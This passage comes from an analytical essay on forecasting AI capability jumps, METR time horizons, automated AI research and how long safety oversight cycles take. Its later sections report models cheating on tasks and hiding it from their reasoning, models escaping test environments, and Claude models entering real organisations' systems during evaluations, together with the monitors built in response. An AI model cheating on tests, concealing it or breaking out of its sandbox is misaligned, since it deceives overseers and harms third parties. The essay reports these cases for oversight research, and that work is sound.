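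This arithmetic explains much of the dispute over "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that nobody can predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the suddenness might come from the choice of metric. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), measures such as exact match showed sharp jumps, while the probability the models assigned to each correct piece of text improved smoothly with scale. That probability corresponds to per-step success in the example. Another survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that the team behind BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, had already noticed in 2022 that abrupt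 leaps disappeared when they gave partial credit.

Better scoring doesn't remove every jump. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers. This is a strong counterexample to the claim that all emergence is an artefact of scoring, but it concerns one artificial task and doesn't show how often large models acquire useful skills this way. The 2025 survey also reports that the results of repeated training runs can fall into two clusters. A skill can then be all or nothing in any one model even if the share of runs that acquire it rises gradually.

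For safety, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. If an attacker's model has to complete ten steps to shut down a power company's network, completing seven doesn't cut the power. The rise from 3 to 60 percent matters to the network's defenders, even if a smoother metric would have let them predict it. Schaeffer's argument is therefore encouraging about forecasting dangerous abilities, but it doesn't show that they are any less dangerous. Testers can use per-step success to predict when a dangerous task will become feasible, and the whole-task score to decide when safeguards must be in place. However, they need to know the steps in advance, and a model that corrects its own mistakes will do better than the simple formula predicts.

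Two studies from 2024 examined how predictable such scores are. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, compared about 100 public models and explained their performance with a small number of underlying abilities. Several supposedly emergent skills followed smooth S-shaped curves that the researchers could predict from small models. They could also predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from its results on simpler tests. David Owen's study, which Ho and colleagues cite, also found roughly S-shaped curves, but forecasting was especially hard before scores reached the steep part. This weakness matters because a developer most wants a warning about a dangerous ability while models still score close to zero on it.

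### Missing models and hidden skills

A fit through a few widely spaced models can't reliably distinguish a jump from a change of slope. Anthropic keeps its own version of the capabilities index. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a 2026 post, estimates from Anthropic's graph that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview about 161 in April. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months. Anthropic estimated how much progress had sped up under different assumptions about when the change began. If it began with Opus 4.5, growth slightly less than doubled, from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. If it began one model later, with Opus 4.6, growth more than quadrupled, from 15.7 points a year to 67.4.

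More data became available in November, when METR published a graph of Anthropic's index. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew it several ways in *dprkay's Shortform*. Some versions fitted well with a jump at Mythos followed by a steeper slope, and others with a steeper slope alone, depending on which models were included.

Release schedules also make it harder to check for jumps. A company's best internal model may improve every week while the public sees nothing for three months and then a large step. Analysts have to fill these gaps. Carrying the last record forward until somebody beats it produces a staircase, while drawing a straight line between records may hide a real jump. Epoch AI tried both methods and reached the same broad conclusions. Internal results would be better, but outsiders rarely get them. METR saw non-public evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration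 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

Putting different companies' models on one curve can also mislead. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argued in late 2026 that the industry's break from trend in 2024 was really a break in OpenAI's trend, and that Anthropic's came about a year later. A developer with an iterative safety plan should therefore check for jumps in its own series of models as well as in the industry's best.

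A broad index is steadier than any one benchmark because unrelated surprises partly cancel out, but averaging over skills can also hide a leap in one dangerous skill. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores lower overall, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167. The mix of tests may also explain why Epoch's index and Anthropic's disagree. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics drives more of the movement at the top of Epoch's.

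Even a good index covers only the abilities that its benchmarks test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the organisation's standard for an employee. In METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities most relevant to automated AI research are becoming harder to measure. Developers therefore need to test separately for jumps in the skills they fear most, such as hacking, as well as for jumps in a broad index.

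### How often past technologies jumped

AI Impacts looked for discontinuities in 38 technological trends drawn from 21 case studies. Twenty of the trends had at some point gained ten or more years of progress at once, and 15 had gained a century or more. Many of these gains depend on how the researchers drew a trend through messy earlier data. AI Impacts' summary, *Discontinuous progress in history*, counts events instead of trends. It lists ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress and five that clearly brought between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 events departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but the earlier record was too unclear for the group to be confident that they were discontinuities.

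These figures overstate how often technologies jump. AI Impacts acknowledges that it deliberately looked for discontinuous technologies, so its sample is probably heavily skewed towards them. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post, attempts a fairer estimate using 50 technologies. Its author found seemingly big discontinuities in 12 of them and guessed that a third of those would survive closer study. That gives 4 in 50, or 8 percent, which the author thought might still be too high.

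An 8 percent base rate is mildly reassuring, but it covers only leaps of a century or more of progress. The chess software that gained five years of progress in 2007 would not count as even a moderate discontinuity, yet a five-year leap in general AI ability would overwhelm a safety team that needs six months per model. A jump matters to an iterative safety plan if it exceeds the safety margin, however many years of progress it represents.

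### The record since 2024

The introduction of reasoning models is the clearest candidate for a recent jump in a broad index. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to models without reasoning, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and another to reasoning models from o1-mini onwards. It included only models that scored higher than every earlier model of their kind. The first line rises by about 6 points a year and the second by about 14. When OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, the reasoning line was nearly 5 points above the non-reasoning line, equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate. The full o1 model scored 142.7 that December. The non-reasoning line predicted 134.3 for that month, with a 90 percent prediction interval reaching about 139. By AI Impacts' measure, o1 arrived about sixteen months early, which is far less than ten years but more than enough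 to disrupt a six-month testing schedule.

It is less clear whether this was a jump relative to inputs. Epoch AI notes that developers were also giving models more compute to answer each question and using more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. If these inputs surged, capability might have risen smoothly relative to them.

Even the jump in calendar time is uncertain. In Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis, two separate lines forecast best on three of four metrics: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. But on each of these, several smoothly steepening curves did nearly as well. The fourth metric, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed neither a jump nor a faster trend. But it had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so a real change might not have shown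 up.

The index has since risen steadily. Thirteen models set new records between September 2024 and June 2026, and none scored more than about 1.7 points above the reasoning-model line, which is roughly six weeks of progress. This is weaker evidence than a successful forecast, because Epoch AI fitted the line to those same models.

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 tested the forecast. The line predicted about 168 points for that date, with a 90 percent interval from 164 to 174. The model scored 174, at the upper edge of the interval and about five months ahead of the line. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) calls the score notable but "just one data point". Measurement changes could account for part of the gap. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new scoring method that Epoch AI adopted after making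 the forecast. The method moved the stronger models' scores by only about one point on average, but Epoch AI's published figure for GPT-6 Astra had also risen from 166 to 169 by November. If the next few models fall back towards the line, Fable 5.2 will look like ordinary scatter. If they stay five months ahead of it, there was probably a jump, and if they pull further away, the trend has become steeper.

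When a test like this finds no jump, developers can reasonably extrapolate to the next increase in inputs. If capability has risen steadily through several tenfold increases in compute, another tenfold increase will probably bring a similar gain, and they can prepare safeguards for it. But the test doesn't show when that increase will arrive. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of AI computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. At the recent rate, the amount added each quarter takes two and a half years to grow tenfold. At the 2023 rate, it would take fifteen months.

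## Measuring whether progress is speeding up

A capability curve can pass every test for jumps while its doubling time shrinks, so steepening needs a separate test. If a metric H grows exponentially, its logarithm rises in a straight line:

log₂ H(t) = a + t/d

where t is the date, a sets the starting level and d is the doubling time. The simplest test for steepening compares this line with a pair of lines, one with doubling time d₁ before some break date and one with a shorter doubling time d₂ after it. The pair will always fit past data at least as well, because it has more numbers to adjust. A tester therefore has to penalise the extra numbers or, as Epoch AI did, check which version better forecasts models that came later.

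The period after the break also has to be long enough for growth to outweigh measurement error. Suppose a metric really doubles every four months, but each measurement could be too high or too low by a factor of two. Over two years the metric doubles six times, and someone comparing the first and last measurements would count between four and eight doublings, or a doubling time of three to six months. Over six months the same errors could make the metric appear to fall slightly or to double more than three times. More measurements help, but the latest change in speed is always the hardest to establish.

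### How METR computes a time horizon

Most claims about shrinking doubling times rely on METR's time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, partly because AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. The time human experts took to complete a task also predicted quite well whether a model would succeed at it.

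METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. If too few people have completed a task, it uses an expert's estimate. Each model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In symbols, the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t is

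p(t) = σ(b(log₂ H − log₂ t))

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the benchmark model above, b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the time horizon, where the model succeeds half the time.

METR also uses the same curve to estimate an 80 percent horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons for recent models, taken from METR's data file in October 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has a 50 percent horizon of about 4.9 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 49 minutes. On that curve, each doubling of task length divides the model's odds of success by about 1.7, so it should complete a ten-hour task a little more than a third of the time.

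The choice of reliability level can change how fast progress appears to be. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Between the two models, the 50 percent horizon grew by a factor of 2.4, to about 12 hours, but the 80 percent horizon grew by a factor of only 1.4, to about 70 minutes. A doubling time estimated from these two models alone would be about two months at 50 percent reliability and about five months at 80 percent. The margins of error are wide enough for this difference to be noise, and METR finds that the two horizons follow very similar trends over longer periods.

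A time horizon also doesn't measure how much of a job a model can do. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people who set the human times know as little about each project as a new contractor would. Real work is messier, and METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks.

### From seven months to four

METR first estimated, in March 2025, that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The doubling time depends on both the set of tasks and the year the trend begins.

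| Models in the trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The top row uses the old estimates for the earliest models in both columns, because METR didn't retest them. The widely quoted figure of about four months is the 131 days for models since 2023. Starting the trend in 2023 instead of 2019 shortens the doubling time from 196 days to 165, and switching to METR's new set of tasks shortens it further to 131. About half of the shift from seven months to four therefore came from the new tasks, which lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 and raised them for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. METR considers the new set an improvement, so the shorter figure may well be the better one,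 but the difference between the two figures isn't entirely a change in how fast AI improved.

For the trend since 2023, METR gives a 95 percent interval of 107 to 161 days, which excludes the old seven-month figure. The interval accounts for the choice of tasks and luck in individual runs, but not for the choice of starting year, and a tester who has already seen the curve can easily pick a flattering one. METR's new estimates are 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 3.6 for the November 2023 version, so a trend that starts in 2024 begins just after a flat stretch.

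METR's new estimates suggest that growth in the time horizon sped up once, around 2024, rather than continuing to speed up through 2025, though a handful of models is too few to be sure. The horizon rose from 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 GPT-4 to 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, doubling about every 117 days. It then rose to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling about every 113 days. Starting from GPT-4o instead, at about 5 minutes in May 2024, gives a doubling time of 80 days up to Sonnet 3.7, which makes the later growth look slower.

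The evidence for 2026 is harder to read because the best models can now do nearly all of METR's tasks. In mid-January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains why the result for Opus 4.6 made that seem much too low by early March. But the confidence interval for that result ran from about 5 hours to 66. It included what extending the trend from Opus 4.5 would have given at both the old seven-month doubling time (about 6 hours) and the four-month one (about 7.5 hours). METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI).

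METR warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it had placed Anthropic's Mythos Preview at about that level. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, which, taken literally, means a fixed doubling time. The models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. Some had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

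### Criticism of the trend

In November 2026, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler checked how much METR's results depend on its estimates of human times, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known, although some times come from only a few attempts and the average leaves out people who failed. ErnestScribbler found that counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and that a plausible systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect it. Only an error that grows with task length would. ErnestScribbler names one such possibility, that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which only METR has the data to check.

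A more serious challenge to the trend comes from records of real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task that their models complete 80 percent of the time. It also extends METR's trend with scores from a capabilities index, which gives 26.7 hours for the best models of 1 September 2026. That is 133 times the estimate from OpenAI's data and 177 times the estimate from Google's, which implies that the horizons on real work were about 12 and 9 minutes.

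Part of the gap may come from the way people assign work. If 15 percent of the tasks staff assign are impossible or hopelessly vague, a model has to complete 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall, and may manage that only on very short ones. Naam's 26.7 hours is also an extrapolation, not a METR measurement. A constant gap, however large, would not change the doubling time. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated trend, which does bear on whether progress is speeding up. If that continues, progress on tests with clear answers will have sped up without a similar change in everyday research. Epoch AI similarly warns that the three metrics on which it found a faster trend mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can easily train models by trial and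 error.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody knows whether going from one-hour to two-hour tasks takes as much added ability as going from 50 hours to 100. If the second step takes less, the time horizon's doubling time could shrink even while ability rose steadily. This is a good reason to distrust general claims that AI is accelerating. It is a weaker objection to claims about a particular metric, and a safety team can choose a metric whose units matter to it, such as the length of an attack that a model can carry out unaided.

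### Code, polls and trials

Companies can observe their own research directly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on how far the company has automated its work, gives several figures. The best known is that the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The essay also reports an eightfold increase over the 2021–2025 average, which is a different comparison because output had begun to rise in 2025. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the merged code.

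Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their value. Some of the new code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would have been unlikely to assign someone to them for four years, so the company didn't save four years of research.

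Anthropic dealt with that problem in a March 2026 staff poll by asking only about projects people would have worked on anyway. It asked 130 people from its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey in its review of the company's February risk report, citing the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk.

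People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, with AI tools allowed on some tasks and forbidden on others. Afterwards the developers believed that AI had cut their working time by about 20 percent, but it had slowed them down by 19 percent, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same ratio, their fourfold gain would shrink to about 2.7-fold. There is no particular reason to expect the same ratio, though, and the tools of early 2025 were far weaker, so the trial is better evidence about the reliability of polls than about the effect of current AI.

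Such trials have become harder to repeat. Developers who rely heavily on AI may refuse to take part if they have to do half their tasks without it, and those who remain are probably the ones it helps least. METR (2026) has explored using transcripts of coding agents to estimate the time saved. This avoids the recruitment problem, but somebody still has to guess how long a person would have taken.

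### Tests of research skill

Anthropic repeats one test with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the size of the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is and doesn't translate into faster training of real models. The test shows rapid improvement at a well-defined part of research, but two results give only an average rate of improvement, so they can't show whether it was accelerating.

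Choosing what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic searched records of real research sessions and found 129 moments when a researcher had pursued a direction that led nowhere for a while. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the human's choice. It preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion 51 percent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time.

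The selection favours the models, since the human went wrong in every case. Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been good, and the models won only about 20 percent of those. Nobody knows what share of ordinary research decisions belongs to each group, so these results don't show whether Claude has better judgement than the staff. The comparison between models is fairer because both were tested on the same cases. But with only 129 cases, the 13-point improvement is about twice its standard error if the two sets of verdicts are treated as independent. The improvement is probably real, but it is weak evidence of a trend.

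OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company reported that its agents complete 46 percent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. These reports are compatible because a system that sometimes completes a three-day task may still fail at many three-hour ones. The success rate is more useful for measuring the speed of progress, provided OpenAI keeps publishing it and researchers don't delegate harder work as the agents improve.

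### From research output to capability

Even a true fourfold gain in a researcher's output wouldn't make AI progress four times as fast. Suppose that writing code takes half of a research team's time and AI makes that half eight times faster. Work that used to take 16 weeks now takes 9, so it is about 1.8 times as fast. If the coding took no time, the work would still be only twice as fast. Amdahl's law describes this limit, and Anthropic has run into it. As Claude produced more code, human review became the bottleneck. Experiments also need computing power, which AI-written code doesn't supply. OpenAI likewise expects its overall progress to lag behind its figures for code and experiments.

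The growth equation in DeepMind's plan supports the same conclusion. If its exponent λ were 0.5, four times the research effort would only double the rate of improvement at a given level of software. That rate would then fall as new ideas became harder to find, so a one-time gain in productivity would speed up progress only temporarily.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. The most direct measure of the speed of AI progress among them is compute efficiency, the yearly reduction in the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If AI is speeding up the discovery of better methods, this reduction should grow and stay larger. Better data or larger training runs can also improve efficiency, so the metric can't identify the cause on its own. It also doesn't show the best achievable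 score.

Other metrics can help show whether AI automation is causing the speedup. If it is, researchers would spend less time writing code and running experiments and more time directing AI and checking its work. The company would use a growing share of its computing power to run AI workers internally, and would spend more of its research budget on computing relative to salaries. Headcount is a less reliable sign. Automation could let a company employ fewer researchers, but Chan and colleagues note that people may become more valuable while AI still depends on them for direction, so a company that is automating quickly could keep hiring.

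The strongest evidence would combine these measures. If compute efficiency improved faster while the number of researchers and computing power for experiments grew at their old rates, and researchers were handing more of their work to AI, automated research would be the most likely explanation. OpenAI now publishes some of the necessary figures, including agent use relative to labour costs, how researchers divide their time and its own version of the capabilities index. Comparable figures from other developers are scarce. Researchers also lack good tests of the ability to generate and choose research ideas. They also need controlled comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams on the same research tasks, repeated as models improve.

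### How much automated research explains

METR came closest to combining the different kinds of evidence in its autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks on the work, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR found that Anthropic's capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had over the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

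Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave speed-up factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

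METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the speed-up is 1.9 and the guess refers to the extra speed, then without AI's help Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The public can't check the 80 percent figure. METR saw estimates of Anthropic's algorithmic progress, which are close to the compute-efficiency metric that Chan and colleagues recommend, but Anthropic didn't allow METR to describe them.

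Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In its public risk report in August, it said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

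There is fairly strong evidence that capabilities on software and mathematics tests have grown faster since about 2024. Automated research can explain little of that initial speedup. At Anthropic, the amount of code each engineer merged stayed flat through 2024, and Claude wrote only a few percent of it before February 2025. Reasoning models and the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning are better explanations. Developers cannot keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly once it takes up much of their computing power.

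The evidence for a second change, at Anthropic since late 2025, is weaker, but automated research plays a much larger part in it. Some of this second change may be a delayed version of the first, if Anthropic broke from trend a year after OpenAI did. That would fit METR's finding that other factors mattered more in late 2025, and would help explain why the speed-up looks smaller across the whole industry. AI has probably contributed substantially since then, given how much of the engineering it now does, but the 80 percent figure is a judgement based mostly on evidence that outsiders cannot see.

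The doubling time has fallen twice, but it may not keep falling. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. AI can't yet contribute on its own to the most important parts of model training, but Anthropic's researchers told METR of early signs that it might soon. If AI's contribution to research is causing the acceleration, Anthropic's progress should keep speeding up as its models improve. If progress instead levels off at about twice its old rate, each six-month safety study of a model will span about a year's worth of progress at the old rate, but that amount will stop growing.

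## Timing the oversight cycle

The six-month safety study is only an illustration. Developers rarely publish the length of a whole oversight cycle, so estimates have to come from the dates of particular tests, failures and repairs, and the time between these events varies enormously. In August 2026 OpenAI took a few days after getting test results to reach a conclusion about a dangerous capability. In the same month Anthropic discovered an incident that had happened in January.

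*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute (AISI), May 2026) divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A problem can be discovered at any of these points, and the stages of work that follow are much the same in each case.

| Stage | What it has to wait for | What can happen at the same time |
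|---|---|---|
| Build tests hard enough for the new system | Nothing, although somebody has to try them out to set their difficulty | Training of the system |
| Draw out the system's full abilities | A working version of the system | Further test building |
| Run the tests and interpret the results | Suitable tests and a good way of drawing out abilities | Any number of separate tests |
| Find the cause of a problem | Somebody noticing the problem | Temporary containment |
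| Fix it | The cause, if the repair is to last | Building a test for the same fault |
| Verify the fix | The finished repair and a test that can detect the fault | Checks on other repairs |
| Decide whether to go on | The results of the other stages | Very little |

The length of the cycle depends on the stages that must happen in sequence. Suppose that building tests takes four months, eliciting the system's abilities and running the tests takes one, finding the cause of a problem takes two, fixing it takes one, and verifying the fix takes half a month. The cycle lasts four and a half months if the tests are ready when the system is, but eight and a half if the system is too strong for them and new ones must be built. More computers would shorten the month of testing but might do little to speed up the search for a cause.

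### Building hard enough tests

METR's time-horizon tasks show how quickly AI models can outgrow a good set of tests. The enlarged set from January 2026 could measure the strongest models for only about three months, until Mythos Preview reached the set's 16-hour limit in April. METR warned about that limit in May, and longer tasks appeared six months later, in November. Building them may have taken more than six months, since METR could have started before May.

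Delay also raises the standard that new tests have to meet. With a doubling time of about four months, the time horizon grows almost threefold in six months. A test set that could measure time horizons up to 16 hours in May would need to reach about 45 hours in November to be equally useful. Timing an expert on a 45-hour task takes more than a working week. Hiring more experts allows more measurements at the same time, but each one still takes as long.

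When developers run out of useful tests, they have to rely more on judgement. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. To rely less on such assessments, the company had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5.

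Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its current policy on catastrophic risks, took effect in July. It doesn't specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, because Anthropic thinks AI is developing too rapidly for that. This avoids tying decisions to obsolete tests, but it may also delay some test design until a model is close to the threshold, when there is least time for it.

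### Drawing out abilities and interpreting results

A model's first score on a test can be well below what it is capable of. To draw out its full abilities, testers improve its instructions and tools, let it reason at length, or give it several attempts and keep the best. Anthropic found that this work suffers under a deadline. Its 2023 policy called for evaluations every three months. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished the latest round three days late, which had given its teams time to improve the work. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing. Some of its evaluations had still left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step.

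The 2023 policy also included a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic admitted that it had not designed one group of evaluations to establish this buffer, and that it couldn't use its techniques to predict a buffer with any confidence. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were rising fairly smoothly with scale, so in effect it was relying on that smoothness because it couldn't measure the buffer.

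Anthropic's policy that took effect in February 2026 commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The reports cover all its public models and any internal ones that it thinks pose significantly greater risks. This interval limits how long outsiders wait for an account of the risks. But the oversight cycle can be longer than this, because a report may describe a fault that nobody has fixed, or shorter, because several models may come out between reports.

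OpenAI has put more emphasis on speed. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), it explained that advances in reasoning allowed it to improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It had therefore built a growing set of automated evaluations, while continuing to do slower, expert-led "deep dives". In May, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) contrasts the company's account with a Financial Times report that it had given testers less than a week for safety checks on an upcoming model. A week may be enough to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to improve how testers draw out a model's abilities or to investigate a strange result.

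A few days of testing can be enough to warn that a model may be dangerous. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, describes evaluations of the company's forthcoming Astra model "over the past few days". Those evaluations and expert assessments had led OpenAI to conclude the night before that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, the level at which its framework requires safeguards during development. Ruling them out would have been harder. One impressive performance can show that a danger is hard to rule out, but to rule it out, testers have to be confident that nobody could get much more out of the model than they did.

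Interpreting results takes time because a high score may be misleading. In July 2026 AISI described models that appear to complete a difficult task but have actually exploited a flaw in the task or its environment. Every model AISI tested for such cheating attempted it. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. Computers can run thousands of tests overnight, but testers then have to work out which successes are genuine, and a single scoring script may not be enough to do that.

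### How long problems go unseen

The search for a cause can't begin until somebody notices a problem. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives unusually precise dates for this stage. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic began searching its own test records on 23 July. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. On 27 July it sent notices to the three organisations. The two it reached had not detected the activity themselves.

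Anthropic took longer to find a fourth incident, which occurred in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The first search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed the group of records containing the incident. Anthropic came across those records in August while assembling material for METR. It then searched about 481 million records. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

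The delay was therefore about three months for the earliest April incident and seven months for the January one. Searching took very little of that time, since the first three cases turned up within a day of the search starting. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. The company relied mainly on the test environment to keep the models off the internet, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the environment knew that it allowed internet access.

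This kind of delay is probably easier to shorten than most parts of the cycle. Anthropic has since built monitors that stop a test when a model tries to leave its environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. It also plans to keep records of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for problems. But people still have to specify what the monitors should detect. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, and without that disclosure the April incidents might have gone unnoticed for longer.

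Testing before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, partly because it was rare. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A tester who examined a thousand runs chosen at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing even one of the six. A well-chosen test could have revealed the problem much sooner, because the incidents depended on particular faults in the test environments. But Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

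Chan and colleagues recommend that companies regularly review how well their oversight caught past defects in their research. Such reviews could show how long serious defects go unnoticed compared with minor ones. Chan and colleagues expect the reviews to take more effort than any other oversight measure they suggest to companies. Without them, a company may record an oversight cycle as finished when some of the defects it was meant to catch are still undiscovered.

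### Causes, repairs and checks

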